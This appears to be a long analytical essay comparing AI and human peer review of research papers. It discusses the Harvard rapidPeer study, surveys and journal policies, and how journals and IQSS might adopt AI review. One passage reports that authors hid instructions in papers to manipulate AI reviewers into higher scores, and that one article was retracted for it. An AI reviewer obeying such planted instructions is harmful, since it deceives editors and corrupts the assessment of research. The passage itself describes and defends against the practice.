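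The survey afterwards drew 5,834 responses from authors and programme committee members, each about a single review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements covering nine criteria, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three, since respondents thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

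Only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, so they cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Biswas and colleagues warn about self-selection, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. The AI reviews also had an advantage because they didn't give scores. An author who has just received a low score from a human reviewer may judge that review more harshly. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

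Committee members were less enthusiastic than authors. About half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Nearly as many (46.6%) agreed that it had raised something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) got a different result in the life sciences. For *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, they contacted 408 researchers who had used Review Commons, a service that, like rapidPeer, reviews preprints without deciding whether to publish them. The researchers received an AI review from a tool called qed and compared it with the human reviews they already had. The 109 who rated both preferred the human reviews on five of seven qualities, including insight and constructiveness, and rated both kinds of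 review about equally for clarity and politeness.

The comparison put qed at a disadvantage because each author compared one qed review with all the human reviews together, usually three. Three people will almost always cover more than one reviewer of any kind. The authors also knew which review was which. Two of the three researchers who ran the survey had founded the company behind qed and the third manages Review Commons, so there were interests on both sides, though the result the founders published didn't favor their product.

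Li concludes from such studies that AI reviews are generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers", but the two surveys don't support such a firm conclusion. Authors at AAAI-26 favoured the AI reviews on most criteria. In the other survey, the authors who favoured human reviews were comparing three human reviewers with one AI reviewer.

### Medical journals

Results from medical journals also conflict. In 2026, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded that AI can screen papers for basic errors but "lacks insight, critical judgment, and contextual awareness". King and Worthington give the details: for 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reports raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT's. *Just Ask the Model*, by Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), reports that the AI reviews paid less attention to interpretation and originality.

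AI reviews scored higher than human reviews in a study at a cardiology journal. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts, 20 that the journal had accepted and 20 that it had rejected, and generated 41 more reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format, removing headings and numbered lists that might reveal AI authorship, and two editors scored them without knowing their source.

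The editors scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human reviews. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews scored higher on five criteria (focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness), but their table also shows a statistically significant lead on a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript. Because the average AI review scored so close to the maximum, the scale could do little to distinguish good AI reviews from excellent ones.

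They also compared the reviewers' recommendations with the journal's decisions, which King and Worthington didn't attempt. The AI recommendation matched the decision for 27 of the 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 manuscripts that had one (71.9%). The human reviewers had an advantage, because the editor had presumably read their reports before deciding. The AI did about as well without influencing anyone, which is to its credit. But tossing a coin would have matched about half the decisions, and with only 40 manuscripts, the AI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%.

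AI models' recommendations vary a good deal between experiments. In the cardiology study, the models recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews and human reviewers in 36% of theirs. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology-related journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting only 2% and revising nearly all the others.

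A smaller test at the *BMJ* matters mainly because its models are old. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, review five submissions. One experienced editor scored those 25 reviews and ten human ones on a standard eight-question form. The AI reviews scored higher on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.1 out of 5 against 2.7), on comments about writing, tables and figures (3.7 against 1.8), and on constructiveness (4.0 against 3.0). These results are preliminary, and the team plans to extend the study to 200 submissions.

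All these comparisons depend on someone's opinion of a review. Brian and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Li describes, avoided this by planting errors in clinical trials and checking who found more of them. The right answers were known, so a judge's taste for AI prose or long reviews couldn't affect the result. This experiment is probably the one behind the N + 1 report in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

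### Paid experts in social science

The human reviews most like rapidPeer's come from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and other social sciences and publishes the evaluations without accepting or rejecting the papers. Klotzbücher and colleagues, who worked with The Unjournal, gave GPT-5 Pro the same guidelines as the experts, using a single prompt and no web search. They then compared the model's ratings of 45 papers with the experts' ratings.

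One comparison tested whether GPT-5 Pro would rank papers in the same order as experts. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two raters put the papers in exactly the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. On overall quality, the agreement between two experts was 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's agreement with the experts' average rating was 0.52, but an average varies less than one person's rating and so is easier to agree with. Correcting for that lowered the figure to 0.44, practically the same as between two experts.

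GPT-5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, which wasn't very well. It gave higher ratings on average (80.6 out of 100, compared with the experts' 74.2) and avoided extreme ones. It rated openness in sharing data and methods 17 points lower than the experts did, but the experts didn't agree with one another at all on that measure.

This design can't show that AI is better than the experts, because it uses their ratings as the standard. A model that noticed a fatal flaw everyone else had missed would score lower for it. Klotzbücher and colleagues also compared the written criticisms, using GPT-5.2 Pro as the judge. GPT-5 Pro raised nearly all the experts' main concerns about some papers but missed important ones about others.

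### The comparisons side by side

| Study | AI reviewer | Papers | Judge or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82, *Nature*-family journals | 45 specialists | GPT-5.2 ahead of the best human on single criticisms; best human slightly ahead of it on whole reviews |
| Biswas and colleagues | Multi-stage system | 22,977, AI conference | Authors and committee members, who knew which review was AI | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
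| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | 119, *BMJ Open* | Content of the reports | Humans ahead |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | 40, cardiology journal | Two editors, who didn't know | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| Alahdab and colleagues | Five older models | 5, *BMJ* | One editor | AI ahead on three of eight questions |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed | Life science preprints | 109 authors, who knew | Humans ahead on five of seven qualities |
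| Brian and colleagues, described by Li | AI models | Clinical trials | Planted errors | AI apparently ahead |
| Klotzbücher and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro | 45, social science | Agreement with paid experts | About the same as between two experts |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | 124, social science drafts | GPT-5.5, and three former editors who didn't know | AI ahead in all 132 decided pairs and in 26 of 30 editors' judgments |

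### Why the results differ

The age of the models alone explains little about why human reviewers won some comparisons. The models in the *BMJ* test are among the oldest in the table, and they beat the human reviewers. The choice of model does matter. GPT-5.2 did ten points better than Gemini 3.0 Pro on the combined measure, with the same papers and judges.

Newer models don't always do better on the same test. Kim and colleagues turned their data into a benchmark that rewards an AI reviewer for making good criticisms and for including the good ones that people had made. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5, slightly below the older Opus 4.5's 50.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, below GPT-5.2's 47.4. An AI model does the scoring, and a reviewer's score rises little when it gets better at noticing what people missed. Still, these results don't suggest that moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 would by itself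 turn a reviewer that usually lost to the best human into one that never loses.

Which human reviewers the AI is compared with makes a bigger difference. GPT-5.2's complete reviews were at least as good as the worst human reviewer's 73.4% of the time and the best one's 48.6% of the time, a difference of about 25 points with the same AI reviews, papers and judges. This helps explain why qed did badly against three people at once and why AI did well against the unselected reviewers of a cardiology journal. However, it makes the Harvard result more puzzling. rapidPeer's reviewers were paid and told to be thorough, so Claude's lead over them should have been narrower than the leads in other comparisons, but it was wider.

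The ranking can depend on whether judges score single comments or whole reviews. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slightly higher share of fully successful criticisms than the best human reviewer, but judges usually rated its whole review worse. A reviewer can get a high percentage by making only a few good comments, but judges of a whole review also give credit for making many. Kim and colleagues limited the AI models to five comments, while King and Worthington set no limit, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

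The clearest pattern in the table is that AI won every time editors compared the reviews, at the cardiology journal, the *BMJ* and Harvard. Results were mixed when the judges were specialists in the paper's subject or its authors. Editors may be more easily impressed by thorough, polished reviews. The scoring forms may add to the effect, because both medical forms list qualities such as balance or constructiveness as separate items, so a review that does a little of everything earns points on each.

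The pattern is based on only six editors. The specialists and authors mostly knew which reviews came from AI, so prejudice against AI could also explain the pattern. Comparing unlabelled reviews in a common format, like the cardiologists', would show whether prejudice does explain it.

### What the Harvard design settles

King and Worthington's design addresses the complaint that AI only beats careless referees well. It also ensures that a poor AI result can't be blamed on an outdated model, and it includes both a ranking of whole reviews and a check of individual statements. Unlike the authors in both surveys, their three editors were not told which reviews came from AI, so this could not influence their judgments.

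The choice of judge may have affected the Harvard result. Neither each paper's author nor specialists who had read the paper compared the reviews, and human reviewers did best in other studies when those people were the judges. An easy way to test how much this matters would be to have GPT-5.5 compare the reviews from the *Nature*-family study, which specialists have already judged. If GPT-5.5 chose the AI review for nearly every paper, including those where the specialists preferred the best human review, its verdicts in the Harvard study would be weaker evidence of review quality than they seem.

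In that study, Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, agreed with a specialist about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while two specialists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. However, most of the criticisms were correct, so a judge that called every criticism correct would have done nearly as well. Kim and colleagues also report that AI judges were too lenient towards technically detailed comments, which are common in AI reviews.

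The two studies' accuracy results also differ, and the Harvard audit can't fully resolve the difference. The specialists found 16% of Claude Opus 4.5's criticisms incorrect, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer and 21% for the worst. At Harvard, Claude's error rate was about a third of the experts'. This is partly because the specialists applied a stricter rule, rejecting any criticism they found unclear or slightly doubtful. The Harvard study also used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and gave it one manuscript to read instead of a folder of files. But the Harvard audit would have missed any errors like the complaint about the CERN paper, which took a specialist to recognise.

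King and Worthington also did not report how much AI reviews of the same draft repeat one another. They could work this out because they swapped the roles of Claude and GPT and have reviews by both. An author who asks several models for advice may find that most of the later comments are already in the first review.

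## What the finding means for rapidPeer and for advice before submission

The Harvard result applies more directly to rapidPeer than to any journal, because the human reviews in the study came from rapidPeer. If Claude can give an author better advice the same afternoon, it is fair to ask why IQSS should keep paying experts whose reviews take a month.

### What the authors and the institute have said

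In their abstract, King and Worthington apply the result to journal policy and don't mention the future of their own service. But according to EconoTimes, they stated in their conflict-of-interest disclosure that the findings did not favour rapidPeer.

That statement concerns possible bias. People who run a service built on human reviews would normally want those reviews to do better, so the opposite result is easier to believe. The reported disclosure doesn't show that King and Worthington think the service has lost its purpose, and it doesn't propose closing or changing it.

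IQSS does not appear to have announced any change either. A month after the paper came out, IQSS's roadmap still described a double-blind service for three universities and mentioned neither closure nor AI reviews. IQSS planned to interview users and advertise on a small scale before promoting the service more widely.

The institute's stated aims for the programme don't depend on who writes the reviews. IQSS's *Research Services* describes the programme, under its earlier name, as a way to improve scholarship and speed up its publication. The roadmap adds that the programme should make researchers less nervous about showing unpolished work. If AI reviews do these things better, the institute's own aims are a reason to change the service.

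### A rapidPeer review and an AI review compared

The study measured only the quality and accuracy of the advice. An author choosing between AI and human review would also care about several other things.

| | rapidPeer review | AI review | Measured in the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advice, as GPT-5.5 rated it | 6.0 out of 10 | 8.7 out of 10 (tuned) | Yes |
| Wrong statements about the paper | 15.9% | 5.5% (matched) | Yes |
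| Waiting time | About four weeks | Probably minutes | No |
| Cost | Free to the author; about $500 per submission in 2023 | Probably a few dollars | No |
| Number of reviews | 134 of papers in about seven years | Almost no limit | No |
| Who receives the draft | Service staff and an outside expert | An AI company | No |
| Standing | The author can say an independent expert read the draft | Very little | No |

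The shorter wait matters mainly because it lets authors ask for feedback more often. In a testimonial that IQSS prints, Andrew Reeves of Washington University praises the service for giving researchers feedback "along the way" instead of only on a complete manuscript. But three rounds of human advice would take about three months. An AI model could comment on the design, a rewritten introduction and the whole draft within a week.

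AI reviews are far cheaper than rapidPeer's, but a large research institute wouldn't save much by closing such a small service. At $500 each, reviewing the 124 papers in the study would have cost $62,000, or less than $9,000 a year. Other organisations pay reviewers similar sums. The Company of Biologists, a non-profit publisher, is testing a payment of £220 per manuscript at its journal *Biology Open* for a high-quality review by a set deadline. By comparison, the AI system at the AAAI-26 conference produced reviews for under $1 a paper, and a long review by a leading model with a dozen web searches probably costs only a few dollars.

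The small number of reviews is more of a problem. rapidPeer delivered fewer than two reviews of papers a month, while King and Worthington generated 248 AI reviews for a single study. A shortage of reviewers may not have held the service back, since Notre Dame's Rooney Democracy Institute tells its researchers that the reviewers come from more than 60 institutions. Eligibility, the deliberately modest advertising, or the chore of naming eight to ten potential reviewers may have limited it instead. If few authors want outside advice before submission, adding AI reviews won't make the service much busier.

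Human and AI reviews both carry some risk for an unpublished draft. rapidPeer sends the draft to another expert on the topic, the kind of person best able to use an unpublished idea. With an AI review, the draft goes to a company, and the risk depends on the account's terms. A researcher with a personal account should check whether it offers the protections that King and Worthington arranged for the study's drafts.

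Many of the objections to uploading manuscripts concern reviewers, who are handling someone else's work. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, bars reviewers from giving an AI tool any part of a manuscript, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* Those objections don't apply to authors who upload their own drafts, although co-authors should agree and some data may be restricted. AI also offers a kind of privacy that rapidPeer can't, because no colleague sees an embarrassing early version.

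The human review's clearest remaining advantage is that it might improve a paper's standing with editors. rapidPeer tells authors that acknowledging the service enhances a manuscript's "credibility, transparency, and potential for faster acceptance". It gives no evidence that editors respond this way, and they may have little reason to. The acknowledgement shows that an expert read a draft, but not whether the expert liked it or the authors followed the advice.

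Still, an editor learns more from that acknowledgement than from a statement that Claude reviewed the paper, because anyone can run Claude ten times and mention only the most favorable review. IQSS could test how much the acknowledgement influences editors by showing them the same abstract and first page with or without it and asking whether they would send the paper out for review.

Advice from a colleague can also help a young researcher become known in a field. rapidPeer can't help much with that because its reviews are double-blind.

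### What IQSS could do with the service

The simplest case for closing rapidPeer is that its users no longer need it, since they can buy access to a leading model and use the tuned prompt that King and Worthington published in their appendix. The reviewers could then spend their time on work that AI does less well. But closing the service would end a rare supply of paid human reviews of unpublished drafts, which researchers will need to repeat the comparison with newer models or better judges.

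AI reviews from IQSS would add less than the study's result might suggest, since authors could run the same prompt themselves. IQSS could still provide a paid model on terms that protect the drafts, which would help graduate students most. Limiting students to job market papers makes sense when each review costs hundreds of dollars. At a few dollars a review, IQSS could open the service to every student at the three universities, and probably to researchers elsewhere who have no strong colleagues to ask.

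A service that combines AI and human review looks better than either alone. The author would get an AI review at once, revise the draft, and then send it to a human expert, who wouldn't have to write a page and a half about missing references and unclear figures. The expert would probably still have plenty to add, since in Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, one AI review contained only about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms.

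Researchers who have tried both kinds of review seem to favour this order. Lemberger et al. report that the life scientists in their survey overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check their own work before submission over using it to replace reviewers. Their wish to keep human reviewers is unsurprising, since they had mostly rated the human reviews higher. Their support for the AI check is more informative, because they wanted it despite those ratings.

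IQSS could also show the AI review to the expert and ask what it got wrong or missed. That would help authors who can't tell which of Claude's objections to take seriously. But the expert might start from Claude's list and never form an independent view of the paper. Asking for the expert's main objections before showing them the AI review would avoid most of this problem.

rapidPeer could save money by keeping human reviewers only for certain drafts. The study left out grant proposals, book proposals and pre-registration plans, so it doesn't show whether people or AI review these better. Of the three, pre-registration plans have the strongest case for human review, because a flaw that takes the researcher an afternoon to fix in the plan may ruin the study if no one finds it until the data are in. That makes $500 for a specialist's second opinion easy to justify, even if the AI review is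 usually better.

There is no evidence yet for any of these arrangements, because King and Worthington compared the two kinds of review only as alternatives. The combined service has the advantage of being easy to reverse, since IQSS can stop paying experts if they turn out to add little once authors have revised with AI.

### How researchers already use AI on their own drafts

Authors don't have to wait for IQSS to decide. The main problem with Paul Bloom's trial of Claude was timing, because the paper was already with what Turner calls a top cognitive science journal. Before submission, Bloom could have run the two extra studies recommended in Claude's review, or explained in the paper why they weren't worth the trouble, but afterwards he could only wait for the journal. He regretted not asking sooner, but that doesn't show that Claude was right, because a model's recommendation of more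 studies will often sound like a demanding referee's whether or not the paper needs them. The journal's reports would be a useful comparison, because if its reviewers asked for the same two studies, using Claude before submission would have saved him months.

Bloom described the trial in an essay for the *Chronicle of Higher Education* and called for experiments in which researchers and editors from the sciences and humanities compare human and AI reviews. The Harvard study carries out only part of that proposal, because it covers social science alone and people judged just ten of its 134 pairs.

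Turner recommends that authors give their manuscript and the target journal's reviewer guidelines to a current frontier model before submitting, then draft the response letter they would write if a human had raised the same points. This resembles the study's matched condition, with a journal's guidelines in place of rapidPeer's, so fairly direct evidence supports Turner's advice. The letter is a good addition because an author can skim past an irritating comment, but it is harder to write two sentences explaining why a valid comment is wrong.

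The result also changed Turner's view. In a paper with Agnieszka Swiatecka-Urban and Arjun Krishnan, he had proposed using AI for quality control and consistency while people judged novelty and feasibility. He now thinks that division may be a little too conservative for the part of reviewing that helps authors.

Before showing a paper to colleagues or submitting it to a journal, Erz typically has a model check it for problems he has overlooked. He wants the paper to be as good as possible before he asks other people to spend time on it.

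All three treat AI as a step before human readers, which is also what the life scientists in the survey wanted. But all three are at least willing users, and researchers who tried AI once and got useless comments are less likely to write about it. The accounts show that the practice is easy and that some experienced academics value it, but not how much it improves a paper.

### An experiment on revised papers

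King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved, and better advice may not lead to a better paper. Authors may ignore a correct objection because it came from a machine, or spend a month on a robustness check that changes nothing. They may also take a blunt paragraph from a person more seriously than a polished list from Claude.

To find out, IQSS could order a human review and an AI review of each new draft, put both in the same plain format, and choose at random which one the author receives. A third group would get no review at first, because authors who return to a draft after two months usually improve it without help. Everyone would have the same time to revise and would receive the remaining reviews afterwards.

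Two specialists would then read the original and revised versions of each paper, without knowing which was which or what review the author had received. They would rate both versions and list the serious problems in each. Comparing the lists would show which problems the revision had fixed and whether it had introduced new ones. Authors would also record how many hours they spent revising, since a small improvement may not be worth three weeks of work.

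Journal decisions would be a poor main outcome because they can take years and luck plays a large part in them. Unless the difference in acceptance rates were large, only an enormous experiment could distinguish it from luck.

Even a study using the specialists' ratings would need more papers than rapidPeer can easily supply. Suppose papers revised with AI advice score half a standard deviation higher than those revised with human advice, which would move a median paper to about the 69th percentile. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 63 papers in each of the two groups. At the rate in the study, rapidPeer would take about seven years to collect 126 papers, not counting those for the group that gets no review. Adjusting for the quality of the original drafts could cut the number roughly in half if ratings before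 and after revision correlate at about 0.7. Even then, IQSS would need more universities to join, or a partner that handles more drafts.

The experiment should also test AI the way authors would use it. Giving authors one AI review after four weeks, to match the human review, isolates the quality of the advice but removes AI's advantage in speed. Another group could use the model as often as they liked during those four weeks. Later reviews might catch problems that the authors' revisions had introduced, or they might only list more things to add.

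## What the finding means for journals

King and Worthington tested whether AI gives better advice on drafts, not whether it would help an editor accept the right papers. They also write that they did not measure "the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing". Both matter a great deal to journals, where the authors' policy choices apply. King told Jones that rapidPeer will have to "pivot what the organization does" and called the opportunities to make peer review more efficient enormous: "Imagine a review process that takes a week and a half."

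Journals advise authors as well as choosing which papers to publish, and the study's evidence is mainly about the advice. There is much less evidence on whether AI can choose papers well. In the cardiology study, AI recommendations often matched a journal's past decisions, but that doesn't show that the recommendations were right.

### What King and Worthington propose

According to their abstract, King and Worthington hope that journals can publish faster, improve quality, reduce adversarial interactions and make the process more pleasant for everyone involved. They also warn of "concerning downsides". One of their options would change the order in which authors, AI models and human reviewers deal with a paper. As Turner describes it, it has five steps:

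1. The journal publishes an official prompt for reviewing papers.
2. The author runs the prompt on a draft, revises the draft and repeats this as often as seems useful.
3. The author submits the paper with the final AI review and a letter about any remaining questions or disagreements.
4. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review, made with a prompt that the journal keeps private.
5. The editor asks human reviewers about hard cases, then decides.

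Turner notes that Paul Bloom had made a similar proposal, half seriously, that also included a public prompt.

Suppose the official prompt produces 12 criticisms of a paper on bus fares and school attendance. The author fixes nine and explains in the letter that two rest on a misreading of the data and one would require records that no city keeps. The author has then finished the first round of revision before the editor sees the paper. In ordinary journal review, the author might have waited months for those comments.

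The savings depend on how many papers count as hard cases. A journal that wants two human reviews for each of 500 papers needs 1,000 reviews, or about 4,500 invitations at the current average. If editors sent only one paper in five to human reviewers, they would need 200 reviews and about 900 invitations. King's week and a half is plausible for the other 400 papers, but the hard cases would take about as long as they do now.

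One weakness of the procedure is that an author who generates the official review can run the prompt ten times and submit the mildest result. The journal could prevent this by running the prompt on its own system and keeping every result.

The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the editor has to recognise hard cases mainly from AI reviews, so a paper will look easy if the models miss its main flaw. The journal could check for this by sending a random sample of apparently easy papers to human reviewers. If the reviewers found serious problems in 2% of those papers, the editor could probably trust the sorting, but at 20% the journal would need to send many more papers to people.

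### What journals allow now

Current rules leave little room for this procedure. The philosophy of science journal BJPS (2026) bars referees and editors from sharing any part of a submitted manuscript with AI, including the AI detector Pangram, or using AI to formulate a report. The journal calls the policy precautionary. It considers a rule that is too strict less risky than one that is too permissive, and expects to change the policy as AI and opinion in the discipline change.

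Publishing organisations' general guidance is a little less strict than Elsevier's ban on giving AI tools any part of a manuscript, which makes no exception for private tools. HighWire Press' *Real Experiments, Real Reactions* summarises a speaker's account of guidance from bodies including the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors: people must make the final decision, AI should not produce or replace reviews, reviewers and editors must disclose any use of AI, and nobody should upload a manuscript under review to a public AI tool.

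PREreview, a platform for reviews of preprints, also expects its reviews to have human authors. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes some reviews that seem AI-written but have no AI declaration, and some reviewers who declare AI use but publish many reviews very quickly. The platform wants a policy that makes AI use visible without punishing people for it.

King and Worthington's procedure would satisfy some of these principles. The editor would still decide, everyone would know which reviews came from AI, and a journal could use a protected account. But it would break the rule that AI should not replace human reviews, because most papers would have no human reviewer. A journal bound by that guidance could still adopt the author's AI review and letter and send every paper to human reviewers as before.

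Strict rules are also hard to enforce. Li, who opposes AI reviewing, concedes that bans won't stop it, because a reviewer can always claim to have used AI only to polish a draft. Many reviewers at ICML admitted breaking such a ban. Editors who compare King and Worthington's proposal with purely human review may therefore be comparing it with a kind of review their journals no longer have.

### Similar reviews and narrower research

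An author whose unusual paper is rejected by one journal can try another, where different people will read it. Suppose three in ten reviewers would support such a paper, and each of five journals asks one reviewer. If the reviewers' opinions are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will support the paper. If all five journals use the same model and it always gives the same opinion, the chance falls to 30%.

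Real AI reviews vary more than that, and human reviewers in a field share prejudices too. But the concern has some basis, because the study of *Nature*-family papers found that AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms far more than people do. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because that overlap was between models from different companies.

In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a journal editor describes a paper with sound robustness checks but a doubtful theoretical foundation. The editor looked for two reviewers who had contributed to the earlier literature. Choosing reviewers this way lets an editor focus a review on a paper's particular weakness. An editor can prompt an AI to pay more attention to theory, but that doesn't provide a review from a scholar who has spent years defending a rival theory.

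Nobody has yet measured whether AI reviewing narrows research, and EconoTimes reports that King and Worthington raise the possibility without testing it. But human review also has a record of resisting new ideas, which King and Worthington list among its faults, and an editor may find an AI model's objections easier to overrule than an eminent colleague's. One test would be to give AI models and people the same conventional and unorthodox papers and see whether the models penalise the unorthodox ones more than people do.

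### The influence of a few companies

King and Worthington also worry that a few AI providers would gain too much influence. If most journals relied on two or three companies' models, a tendency in one model's reviews could affect thousands of papers. For example, if its reviews always included a request for another robustness check, researchers in every field would have to do more work to publish, even though no editor had decided that papers needed more checks.

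The standard could also change when a company replaces its model. On the benchmark built from the *Nature*-family reviews, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5.2, so a journal that upgraded automatically might get worse reviews without noticing. Conflicts of interest are possible as well, for example when a model reviews a paper that criticises its maker's products.

Journals could limit this influence by writing their own prompts, recording which model produced each review, and testing new models on old submissions before using them. They could also have another company's model assess papers that concern their main supplier. Switching suppliers is easier than recruiting human reviewers, which gives journals some bargaining power. However, these measures require technical staff, and a small society journal with one part-time editor will probably use whatever its submission system offers.

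### Papers written for the AI reviewer

Authors already write for reviewers, but they don't know who those reviewers will be. If the prompt were public, they could revise until the model found no more problems. Much of this revision would be useful, since review is meant to get problems fixed. But *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that when authors treat useful checks as universal requirements, they shift their attention away from work that earns no reward, such as better theory or exploratory research. This can happen even if the AI only reports to human reviewers which checks a paper has passed.

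Authors can't see the private second prompt, so a paper revised only to satisfy the public prompt should do worse on the private one, while a paper that has really improved should do well on both. The protection is partial because both prompts may run on models that rate papers in similar ways, and authors will gradually learn about the private prompt from editors' letters.

Some authors have gone further and tried to manipulate AI reviewers with instructions placed in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such instructions have appeared in published papers. Taylor & Francis retracted an article in a biomechanics journal after its authors confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). The same report says experiments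 suggest that hidden instructions can raise scores and lead to more recommendations to accept.

Keeping the review prompt private does little to stop an instruction planted in a paper, because the instruction is in the file and can target any model that reads it. Journals need to screen files before a model reads them, and to treat an attempt as misconduct even if it fails. Banning AI reviews wouldn't remove the problem, since authors have a reason to try whenever they suspect that a reviewer will secretly use a chatbot. A journal that runs AI reviews openly can at least screen every file, which a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot probably won't do.

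### Confidentiality and responsibility

Manuscripts under review belong to their authors, and BJPS gives confidentiality and anonymity as its reasons for keeping them away from AI. King and Worthington's procedure avoids part of this problem because authors run the first AI review themselves. For the second AI review, the journal could ask for consent at submission and use an account whose terms keep papers out of training data, as the Harvard study did. Authors who refuse should be able to choose human review, because consent means little without that option.

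It is less clear who would answer for a mistake. An AI model can't apologise to an author, lose its reputation or explain its reasons years later. In an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), a researcher argues that people must make the final editorial decisions and that scientists must stand behind their work, but adds that this might change as AI improves.

The five-step procedure formally satisfies that principle because the editor decides, but whether it does so in practice depends on how carefully the editor reads. Suppose both AI reviews of a paper on a drug's side effects are favorable, and the editor, who isn't a pharmacologist, accepts it in ten minutes. If the dosage calculation is wrong, the editor is responsible but lacked the knowledge to catch the error. With human review, the editor could at least have asked a pharmacologist to review the paper.

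But human review often provides little accountability either. Reviewers are usually anonymous, and few suffer consequences for approving a flawed paper. King and Worthington mention opacity and weak accountability among the existing system's faults. A journal could improve on both arrangements by publishing the AI reviews, the author's letter and a signed explanation of the editor's decision. Readers could then see which objections the editor overruled and why.

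### Having to answer every comment

Li mainly objects that journals would make authors answer long AI reviews point by point. Answering 30 AI comments at 20 minutes each would take ten hours, though the reviewer may have needed only a minute to generate them.

Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal journal cycle. Authors at AAAI-26 mostly favoured the AI reviews, but they did not have to reply to each comment. Authors might tolerate 30 comments as advice but resent having to answer them all.

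King and Worthington's letter would reduce authors' work, because they would only have to explain the disagreements that remain after revision. But each run of the prompt may produce new complaints, so the letter could still be long and cautious authors might keep revising for weeks. Journals could limit the number of runs and have editors mark the three or four points that need a reply, so that authors don't have to judge which complaints matter.

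Li also wants editors to be allowed to discard a review if they strongly suspect that AI wrote all of it. AI detectors can't prove this, as Li acknowledges, so editors will sometimes discard honest work. That mistake is less serious than accusing a reviewer of misconduct, but it wastes a human review that the editor may have spent weeks trying to get.

*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes a related danger outside journals. An anonymous author used AI agents to check research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and announced several problems, but shared no data or code that others could use to check the audit. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job. Kelkar argues that AI review could help science if people use it cooperatively, but will produce an endless stream of papers and replications if they use it against each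 other.

By that standard, the first half of King and Worthington's procedure is cooperative, because authors run the review to improve their own work. The private prompt is closer to an audit, and journals should expect authors to resent it more.

### What peer review is for

Erz wants people to keep reviewing papers even though, unlike Li, he thinks AI does it very well. He sorts people who responded to the study into three groups: those who welcome an escape from unpaid work, those who believe on principle that humans must do peer review, and those who found flaws in the research. He sides with the second and third groups, though for unexpected reasons, and says the paper raises a fundamental question about what science is about.

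That position holds only if peer review has some value besides finding problems in manuscripts, because otherwise journals should use whoever or whatever finds them best. BJPS gives one account of that value in the preamble to its policy. It regards philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding as well as at producing truths. A reviewer who struggles with a difficult argument comes to understand it, but nobody in the field learns anything from an AI review unless they read it.

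This is a good reason for people to keep reading and criticising papers, but a weaker reason to do it through confidential journal reports, because only two or three people read each report. Seminars, published replies and open comments spread understanding more widely. A researcher spared ten routine reviews a year might publish one serious criticism, though many would probably write another paper instead.

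An editor writing in the newsletter Ctrl. Alt. Tim gives a more practical reason for keeping human reviewers. The editor has recommended minor revisions when both reviewers suggested rejection, and has rejected papers with several positive reviews. The text of a review matters, but so do the reviewer's expertise and what the editor knows about the field. For example, if the statistician who invented a method says a paper misuses it, the editor has good reason to take that more seriously than the same criticism from a stranger.

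The editor also claims that AI cannot provide the criticism a review requires. The Harvard study and the specialists' ratings of *Nature*-family reviews make that hard to accept, at least for finding problems. The editor's point about context is stronger. AI reviews come from the same source every time, so a journal editor can learn their usual strengths and weaknesses but can't choose the reviewer for its special knowledge of one paper.

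### Ways to keep human reviewers

Journals can use AI alongside human reviewers, as AAAI-26 did by adding AI reviews to the human ones. The new Alignment journal has surveyed automated tools, grouping them by the human role they replace or assist. Some help editors before review begins by checking for fraud and low-quality AI-generated text or by giving a provisional assessment of a manuscript. These tools could spare human reviewers from reading papers that have no chance of acceptance.

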